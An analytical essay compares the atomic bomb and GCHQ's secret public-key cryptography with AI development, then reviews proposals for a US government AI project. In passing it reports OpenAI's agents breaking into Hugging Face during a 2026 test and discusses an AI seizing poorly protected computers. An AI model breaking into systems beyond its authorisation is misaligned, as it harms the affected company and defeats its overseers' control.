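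### How open physics became secret

The bomb grew out of published science. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that neutrons can split uranium atoms, and he published the result almost at once. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how some physicists then tried to keep further findings secret. In 1933 Leo Szilard had thought of the chain reaction, in which each split atom releases neutrons that split more atoms, but he had kept quiet about it because of its military uses. After Hahn's discovery, three other physicists had the idea independently within about a week. Szilard persuaded one of them, Enrico Fermi, not to publish, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published in March and April 1939. A week after the second paper, the New York Times ran an article on the possibility of large fission explosions, and German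 officials held a secret meeting about fission the same day.

Secrecy came piece by piece after that. Szilard got Fermi to hold back his work on graphite reactors and stopped another physicist from publishing an article on the idea of a plutonium bomb. But an American team still published its creation of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Later the United States blocked such papers systematically, but Soviet physicists noticed that well-known names had disappeared from the journals and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

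The American programme spent only $15 million in its first three years. Large-scale work, the Manhattan Project proper, began in September 1942 and cost about $1.8 billion over the next three years. At its peak in 1944, the project employed just over 125,000 people and used about 0.4% of the country's economic output.

### Why nobody sold half a bomb

The atomic bomb project had no intermediate tools to sell. A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass, and any less gives no nuclear explosion. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the kind used in the Hiroshima bomb, and separating it took more than half the budget. Partly separated uranium had almost no buyers. Reactors came closest to an intermediate product, since all five major powers studied them as a possible source of energy, but nuclear power stations did not supply the public until the 1950s. About two-thirds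 of the money went on building plants, which a private company would have had to pay for years before its first sale. Only governments would have bought the bomb, and the US government paid in advance because of the war.

According to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. The best explosive of 1945 was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that explosives would have taken about 7,000 years to reach the power of the Nagasaki bomb at the earlier rate of progress, assuming that they had improved by a constant percentage a year since gunpowder. Other assumptions about the trend still give more than 3,000 years. Going from twice the power of TNT to 4,500 times takes a little over eleven doublings, so the 7,000-year estimate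 implies that explosives had previously taken about 600 years to double in power.

The jump disappears if the measure is power per dollar.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, with the cost of the project shared among them | $111,000 |
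| American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

These estimates are rough, and the prices for ordinary explosives leave out the rest of the bomb, but they are no evidence that the first atomic bombs were cheap for their explosive power. AI Impacts points out that some theories of gradual progress predict steady cost-effectiveness much more strongly than steady power per kilogram. Nuclear weapons were Christiano's biggest exception to gradual progress, but they may not be much of an exception in cost-effectiveness. Price mattered less in war, though, because one aircraft could now destroy a city.

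People who compare AI with nuclear physics often mean a jump like Yudkowsky's example of the Chicago pile. Grace notes that this is unrelated to the bomb's jump in explosive power, which came from the enormous gap between the energy of chemical and nuclear reactions. An AI takeoff would resemble the bomb rather than the pile only if it drew on a new source of ability far richer than anything developers had used before.

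The people behind the bomb knew roughly how large the jump would be four years before it happened, while the public learned of it in a day. In July 1941 the British government's MAUD report estimated that a uranium bomb would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb was about four times as powerful. The report underestimated cost by much more, putting the price of a plant at less than a fortieth of what the Americans eventually paid. This only partly fits Tomasik's fallback. The team's knowledge grew in small steps, as he would expect, but the team had no weaker atomic weapons to practise with before the first test in July 1945.

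### The American monopoly

A reader of Hanson's posts about UberTool, his imaginary company, objected that the world had seen an "ubertool" in the two atomic bombs dropped on Japan in August 1945, but admitted that the United States was not a small team. Unlike UberTool's products, the bomb also did not improve the laboratories and factories that produced it.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Spies' reports are often thought to have saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Ord estimates from the spies' successes that key ideas leaked even from the heavily guarded Manhattan Project between two months and two years after each breakthrough. The spy Klaus Fuchs supplied a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb in October 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed almost four years to build one.

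A shortage of uranium explains part of the delay. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. The uranium that Soviet forces captured in Germany brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year. The most valuable secret, however, was that a bomb was possible. Until Hiroshima proved this, a government might have spent a fortune on nothing. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately afterwards.

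In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik observed that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union, and thought that a country with the only superintelligent AI might show similar restraint. He also said that an AI monopoly could last longer than the nuclear one, because AI would allow far better surveillance and control than any state had in the 1940s. The American restraint is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States had few bombs at first, whereas a country with a monopoly on AI could copy its weapon as often as its computers allowed. AI Impacts cites a count of nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests, of which four were left.

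### What GCHQ discovered

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to get a shared key safely delivered. If every pair in a group of n people needs its own key, the group needs n(n − 1)/2 keys, or 45 for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. Public-key cryptography instead gives each person one pair of keys. Anybody can scramble a message with the public key, but only the private key unscrambles it. Two strangers can then communicate securely "starting with absolutely nothing in common", as the mathematician Clifford Cocks put it in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*.

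James Ellis of GCHQ proposed public-key cryptography in January 1970. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) traces his inspiration to a wartime engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had suggested that the receiver of a call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver knew what he had added and could subtract it. Ellis showed that a written equivalent could exist but had no practical way to make one. Some of his colleagues thought the idea was crazy.

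Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973 and heard about the problem within six weeks. Overnight, he found a method that relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. Suppose the recipient picks the primes 5 and 7 and publishes their product, 35. To send the number 3, the sender calculates 3^35, divides it by 35 and transmits the remainder, which is 12. The recipient uses the primes to find the powers that undo this. 12^5 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, 12^3 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and the only number below 35 that fits both is 3. An eavesdropper could easily factor 35, but there is no known quick way to factor a product hundreds of digits long on an ordinary computer.

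In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and childhood friend of Cocks, found a different way for two people to agree on a secret while others listen. GCHQ told only its allies about the work. Outside researchers later made all three discoveries again.

| Idea | Secret discovery | Public discovery | Secret lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
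| A method based on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 to 3 years |

Cocks learned of the public version of his method from a copy of Scientific American he read over lunch. GCHQ stayed silent until 1997, 24 years after his discovery, but the method was public for about the last twenty of those years, so GCHQ was only keeping its own role secret. The Register's *GCHQ* (2016) reports that Ellis's original papers remained classified until March 2016.

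### Why the lead was worth little

GCHQ seriously considered using Cocks's method but rejected it. The computers of the day would have needed special hardware and would still have been very slow. Cocks says that Ellis wanted to save money on distributing keys, and the method would have cost more than it saved. Cocks thinks the decision was correct at the time.

Schneier's less flattering explanation is that GCHQ discovered the mathematics but never understood its significance, because armed forces send keys down a chain of command and soldiers rarely need to write to strangers. He says the British did not see the invention as a way to solve the problem of managing keys. This contradicts Cocks, who was there and is probably the better witness. Schneier's stronger example is that the British did not think of digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message and are now among the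 most important uses of the technique. He adds that the first military device to use public-key cryptography appeared only in the 1980s, well after the academic work.

GCHQ kept the method secret for reasons that had little to do with its usefulness. Ellis wrote in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that scientists normally gain from publishing, whereas cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. According to LinuxSecurity's summary of an interview with Cocks and GCHQ's former chief scientist, the agency also wanted to hide how closely it was working with the NSA, its American counterpart.

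But a method that lets strangers communicate becomes more valuable as more of them use it. By keeping it secret, GCHQ cut it off from the banks, shops and software writers who later made it valuable, most of whom GCHQ could not have foreseen. Tomasik's fallback relies on a secret team at least benefiting from its own tools, but GCHQ's staff had public-key cryptography first and did not use it.

### Where AI belongs

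The argument from diffusion depends on whether weaker versions of a technology sell, what the work requires, how large the last step is and how easily others can repeat it. The bomb and public-key cryptography differ on most of these points, and AI does not fully match either.

| Feature | Atomic bomb | Public-key cryptography | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saleable intermediate steps | Almost none | None before the method worked | Many, with large sales |
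| Cost of the inputs | The largest industrial project of its time | A few mathematicians | Very high for hardware, much lower for ideas |
| Visibility of the inputs | Huge plants, hidden by wartime secrecy | Invisible from outside | Visible data centres, hidden methods |
| Size of the last step | Over 2,000-fold in power per kilogram | A new ability, but too slow to use at first | Disputed |
| Ease of rediscovery | Ideas within weeks or years, a bomb in four years | 2 to 6 years | A few months so far |

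Intermediate steps are the least disputed, since companies sell weaker AI. People disagree about how long that will continue. If companies keep their best research models for themselves, as many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected, the final stage could have as few products on sale as the bomb had. Ord also mentioned in 2022 that AI, unlike the bomb, was not a weapon and that companies might lead the work. The point about companies still holds, but the point about weapons is weaker after the June directive and OpenAI's security concerns about Astra.

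On cost, Hanson's view makes AI more like the bomb, because he thinks most progress in software waits for cheaper computing. Spending on AI supports his view. Anthropic's computing agreements are worth up to $807 billion, while the entire American bomb programme cost about $30 billion in 2016 prices. Yudkowsky's view makes AI more like public-key cryptography, which Cocks worked out in an evening at home, because he thinks a few insights could matter more than resources. The Manhattan Project offers some support for this view. Centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods of separating uranium, but the project's engineers gave up on them. After the war, small teams got them to work with fairly minor changes, all based on existing engineering. If AI research has missed something similar, counting data centres will not show who has found it.

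The inputs also determine how easily a leader can keep others out. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson noted that the first to arrive gains a further advantage when a resource is worth much more than the effort of seizing and defending it. Yudkowsky added that any number of people can use a good design, but an AI that took over the world's poorly protected computers could then defend them against other AIs. Uranium ore was a resource of this kind for a few years, until producers turned to the plentiful low-grade ore. Advanced chips may be another. Cocks's method was only a design, and GCHQ owned nothing that could stop Rivest, Shamir and Adleman from finding it.

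Christiano and Yudkowsky still disagree about the size of the last step, and neither case can settle that. The record on rediscovery is clearer, and rivals are only a few months behind the leading AI companies. Ord thinks spying would keep any secret AI project's lead short, and concludes that safety research cannot wait until a project is close to general intelligence. But rediscovery is less dependable than the averages suggest. German physicists measured graphite wrongly, probably because their samples were impure, and never learned that it would work in a reactor. Soviet physicists had published the correct result in an American journal in 1940, but apparently nobody in Germany noticed. If AI is improving fast enough, a lead of a few months could also matter more than four years did with the bomb.

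### Secret leads that nobody can count

These two cases were chosen because they point in opposite directions, so they can't show which outcome is more common. Both projects also succeeded, whereas a list of secret state projects that failed would be much longer, and most of those left little trace. The bomb was built during a world war, when a government could spend 0.4% of national output without telling the public what it was buying.

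The known cases give a distorted picture of how long secret leads last. We can measure GCHQ's lead because outsiders repeated the work and the agency later admitted its own. The admission came partly by chance, because Cocks was due to give a talk on a new idea in the field and GCHQ expected the audience to ask whether he had been involved in the early versions. Schneier wrote in 1998 that nobody outside the NSA knew whether it had invented public-key cryptography even earlier, as it had sometimes claimed.

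Suppose, with invented figures, that governments have had ten secret leads. Outsiders caught up with five of them after four years, and the governments then admitted them. The other five have lasted 30 years and are still unknown outside government. A historian would find only the first five and calculate an average lead of four years, when the true average so far would be 17. Williamson's technique shows how a hidden lead might arise. He wrote in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* that the technique's security depends on nobody discovering a good way to solve the underlying problem. A government that found one could read other people's messages only for as long as it kept the discovery secret.

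Official histories of secret work can be unreliable even after the work is made public. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits Ellis with the factoring method that Cocks invented. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* dates all three men's work to 1973, although Ellis wrote his paper in 1970 and Williamson found his method in 1974. Taken literally, the 1973 date would cut Ellis's lead over Diffie and Hellman from six years to three.

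## Proposals for a government-run AI project

No government has openly taken over its country's leading AI companies, but people in and around Washington have been predicting or proposing it since 2024. Nationalisation means that a government owns or directly commands AI development, instead of regulating what companies do. Most of the proposals do not go that far, and the one programme already in operation is far from nationalisation.

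### From contracts to seizure

In November 2025, President Trump created the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up science with AI. The White House order that set it up, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but its instructions are more ordinary. The department must build a platform that gives scientists supercomputers, government data and AI models. It must also list at least 20 national problems in science and technology and work with companies through partnership agreements. The order does not take over any company or stop companies from selling models.

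A year into the Genesis Mission, about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it, and companies had pledged $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Anthropic alone spent more than three times the companies' pledge on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* counts 297 projects, chosen from over 5,000 proposals, and reports that the teams typically own what they invent, while the government gets the right to use it. One round awarded $159 million to 12 projects, including a model of a fusion device and an attempt to cut some chip design from months to minutes (ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*).

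The programme aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade, which means growth of about 7% a year. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, notes that its director, Darío Gil, disputes reports that his office is diverting other research money to it. Genesis moves AI tools out of the companies and into laboratories that might otherwise have adopted them slowly, which is the opposite of what Tomasik feared a government would do.

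In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI. MeriTalk reported that this was the top item among its 32 recommendations. The Commission wanted Congress to give AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts, and the Pentagon to give the work a DX rating, which requires suppliers to fill its orders before anyone else's, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. The companies could therefore stay private, but the rest of the economy could wait longer for chips.

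It is doubtful that much thought went into this proposal. Hyperdimensional's newsletter article *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* points out that AGI and the Manhattan Project seem to appear nowhere else in the 800-page report, and that the passage reads like an insertion.

Other proposals would set rules for private companies. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, six AI and chip companies signed a commitment at the White House, under which developers let outside evaluators work in their laboratories. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* describes the commitment as voluntary and nonbinding, and calls for compulsory licences instead. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) proposes a second accord, in which each developer would use at least 75% of its computing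 power to serve businesses, researchers and the public. It cites an estimate that developers now use less than 40% to run their models for any purpose. The government would be using its influence to spread AI tools, but a voluntary accord would do little to hold a company to its terms if the company earned more from its own research.

A government can also take control without buying anything. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) explains that the president might be able to force companies to accept contracts and to control who gets essential supplies and facilities. The government could in effect ban frontier training runs outside its own project by claiming most of the advanced chips. During a contract dispute with Anthropic in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he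 could invoke the act.

In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He expected the companies to work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. His main reasons were that no private company could keep its models from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command such a powerful weapon. He presented the project mainly as a prediction.

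In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach writes that by 21 May 2026 the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided the trillions, and nobody had used the Defense Production Act for such a project. Some of the deadlines are still to come. Aschenbrenner had expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself, to help change minds in Washington, but the attack on Hugging Face, a milder case, led to a voluntary accord.

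Some proposals would give the government part ownership of AI companies, and others full ownership. According to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company, and Trump administration officials have held preliminary talks with companies about taking shares or part of the profits. At the end of October, Ackerman (2026) called for full ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. When some readers thought he wanted the state to buy the owners out, as France did at great cost in the 1980s, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, and suggested using the Defense Production Act to seize the companies. The Act is a weak legal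 basis for confiscation, because compelling a company to accept a contract is different from seizing it, and the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property.

| Arrangement | Example | Who could use new models |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and partnerships | Genesis Mission | Customers as before, and more government-funded scientists |
| Contracts with first claim on supplies | The Commission's recommendation | Customers, with fewer chips to serve them |
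| Commitments or licences | White House commitment; Common Dreams | Customers, perhaps after a delay |
| Compelled contracts and control of chips | Defense Production Act | Whomever the government allows |
| A merged defence project | Aschenbrenner | The project and the military first, civilians later |
| Part ownership | Sanders | Depends on how the government uses its votes |
| Seizure | Ackerman | Depends on the new owner |

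Government ownership of an AI company only loosely determines who can use its models. A state could own half of a company and still insist that it sell openly. It could also own no shares but claim so many chips that nobody else could train a comparable model. The argument from diffusion therefore depends more on who controls chip supplies and model releases than on who owns the shares.

### Arguments against a project

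In an article for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" nationalisation (shares or profit-sharing). He argues that competition between firms shows which ideas work, and that officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which firms and technical methods to support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. His argument is strongest against a merged project, which would replace several competing research programmes with one. A government with small stakes in several competitors would leave much of that competition intact.

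The need for money is a weaker reason for a state project than it used to be. Tooze finds the comparison with the Manhattan Project unhelpful in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, partly because the state paid for the bomb, whereas technology companies and Wall Street are paying for AI. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) considered a project that took the same share of national output as the Apollo programme did at its peak, about $244 billion a year. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, or about $52 billion a year. Five companies with commitments of that size would together match the project's annual spending. Including conditional agreements raises Anthropic's total to $807 billion, and three companies with commitments that large would nearly match it.

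A government could still add to this by consolidating the companies' computing power. Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could train a model with 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the trend. Consolidation alone would account for about one of those years. The estimate assumes political support and enough chips, and it leaves out much of the time that researchers need for trial runs before a training run that large.

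Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American race for a decisive lead would provoke China, which might sabotage the project before it finished, through cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres. The project would be hard to hide, because the one Berg and Ho describe would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Secrecy would conceal what the models could do but not the existence of the site, and a rival that had to guess at their abilities might assume the worst.

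Aschenbrenner answers that private laboratories are already handing their work to China through poor security. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said after the November 2026 election that it seemed entirely possible that the Chinese government was stealing American companies' models, but he gave no evidence. If he is right, a secure government project might lengthen America's lead over China by closing off one of the ways AI spreads.

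Staff could also resist. A government can requisition chips more easily than the knowledge in researchers' heads, and people who object can resign. In a footnote to his chapter, Aschenbrenner warned that a chief executive might use superintelligence to seize power, and wrote that such a person would not need employees' cooperation because AI would have automated most of their work by then. The same automation could make a government less dependent on staff.

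But this would help a government only very late. In the earlier example, AI does a share of the research 20 times as fast as people. If half the staff leave and the human part takes twice as long, the project loses 49% of its speed when AI does half of the work, 41% when it does 90%, and 14% when it does 99%. In late 2026, AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, so a government that took over then would have needed most of the researchers to stay. Security rules might remove some of them anyway, since the June directive had already barred many of Anthropic's foreign staff from two models.

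### Testing Tomasik's fallback

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik expected a confidential project to keep near-human tools and to advance in small steps. His expectation about tools still looks right for people inside the project. A project that absorbed the companies would inherit their models, their training methods and most of the people who understand them. It might start better equipped than any single company, because its researchers could combine methods that their employers now hide from one another.

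Isolation would hurt the project somewhat, though less than it might seem. Its researchers could still read published papers and download open-weight models while publishing nothing themselves. But they would not learn from customers, as commercial developers do. GCHQ lost far more by keeping public-key cryptography secret, because that technology is not very useful without outside users, whereas an AI model can be. The project's researchers would also have fewer outside ideas to draw on if the project had already taken the best researchers and most of the chips.

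Tomasik expected small steps because a secret team would have limited computing power. A merger weakens this reason because it raises the limit all at once. Berg and Ho calculated that pooling would give the largest project four to five times its previous computing power. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that is about a year's growth on the day the pooled machines start working together, so the takeover itself could cause a jump.

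Small steps in capability can still come very quickly. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by 10% about every 17 days. If it doubles every month, that takes about four days. Small steps help people stay in control only if someone has time to examine each model before the next is ready. A government could deliberately slow the steps down, and Aschenbrenner thought a clear lead would allow time to pause for safety. But he also expected the project to be racing China.

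The fallback does the least for the public. While companies sell their models, anyone can see roughly what AI can do. A secret project removes that warning, along with the tools people could have used to prepare. Christiano's test of world output would not replace the warning, because a project that sells nothing may add little to it. The state could still use its models on the public's behalf, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and Aschenbrenner wants the project to protect power grids and other vital systems this way. But that would give people outside the project no defence against it or its AI.

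### A project that goes dark for two years

The following example uses invented figures. A government absorbs the leading companies when their best internal model can do tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. Customers have an older model that handles 8-hour tasks, and it stays on sale. For the next 24 months the project releases nothing. If its models' task length doubles every D months, the project ends with

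16 × 2^(24/D) hours.

If the remaining companies can double the length of tasks their AI can complete every E months, the AI available to outsiders after 24 months can complete tasks of 8 × 2^(24/E) hours. The table assumes E is eight months, which gives 64 hours. If the government stops all other frontier work, the task length available to outsiders stays at the original 8 hours.

| Project's doubling time | Task length inside after two years | Ratio to outsiders who keep developing (64 hours) | Ratio to outsiders who are stuck (8 hours) |
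|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 128 hours, about 3 working weeks | 2 | 16 |
| 4 months | 1,024 hours, about half a working year | 16 | 128 |
| 2 months | 65,536 hours, about 33 working years | 1,024 | 8,192 |

If the companies had remained private, with task length doubling every four months and customers always four months behind, outsiders would have had models for 512-hour tasks after the same two years. The ratio of insiders' task length to outsiders' would still have been 2. Two years of secrecy raise it to 16, or to 128 if the government also stops everyone else from making progress.

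With a doubling time of four months, outsiders who keep developing end up with what the project had 16 months earlier, and those who are stuck have what the companies had 28 months earlier. Like the earlier lag figures, these ratios apply better to open-ended work such as AI research than to jobs with a natural limit.

If the project finishes a new model every three months, each one handles tasks about 1.7 times as long as the last. Over the same two years, insiders see eight moderate steps, and they can use the previous model to help them study each new one. The public, limited until then to models that handle 8-hour tasks, sees a single 128-fold jump when the government finally releases its best model. Firms and hospitals then have to start adopting it without having used any of the models in between.

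A less secretive project would avoid much of this. With a four-month doubling time, if the project released every model a year late, outsiders would have 128-hour models at the end of the two years, and the ratio would be 8. Aschenbrenner expected open models a couple of years behind the leaders to keep spreading the benefits, and private companies to develop civilian uses once the initial danger had passed. But at the same doubling time, a two-year lag would raise the ratio to 64. How soon a project shares its models therefore matters to the public at least as much as whether the state runs it.

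### Policy at the end of 2026

In early December, American politics was moving more towards regulation than towards a state project. Democrats had won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate for the Congress due to start in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Future committee leaders were promising to investigate AI companies, and members of both parties wanted stricter controls on chip exports in the annual defence bill. On 4 December, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported that Democrats were demanding action on AI. By late November, Congress had not settled the Genesis Mission's budget. Both chambers had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft offered at most about $468 million for the mission's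 work.

A president who opposes binding rules on AI can veto them. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need the votes of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thought Congress could more easily require better protection against the theft of models, or attach AI measures to spending bills that are hard to veto.

The most restrictive bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a hostile commentary for investors by Heffernan, says the bill would stop all training and modification of systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new department had issued safety rules. Companies that broke the law could forfeit their intellectual property and assets. In the example above, such a pause would keep insiders and outsiders at their current levels,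 so the gap would not grow. The bill had not yet had a hearing when Heffernan's commentary was written, after the election.

Wiblin expects another shock on the scale of the Hugging Face attack to change what Congress will accept. Aschenbrenner made a similar point about the Covid pandemic, when the country shut down and Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks. The lack of a government project in December 2026 is therefore limited evidence about whether there will be one in 2027 or 2028.

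China's State Council promoted the use of AI across the economy in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The American Commission's 2024 report described many Chinese efforts to build advanced models, some run by the state and others apparently private. Neither document rules out a secret project, since a government can encourage everyone to use ordinary tools while keeping a stronger system for itself.
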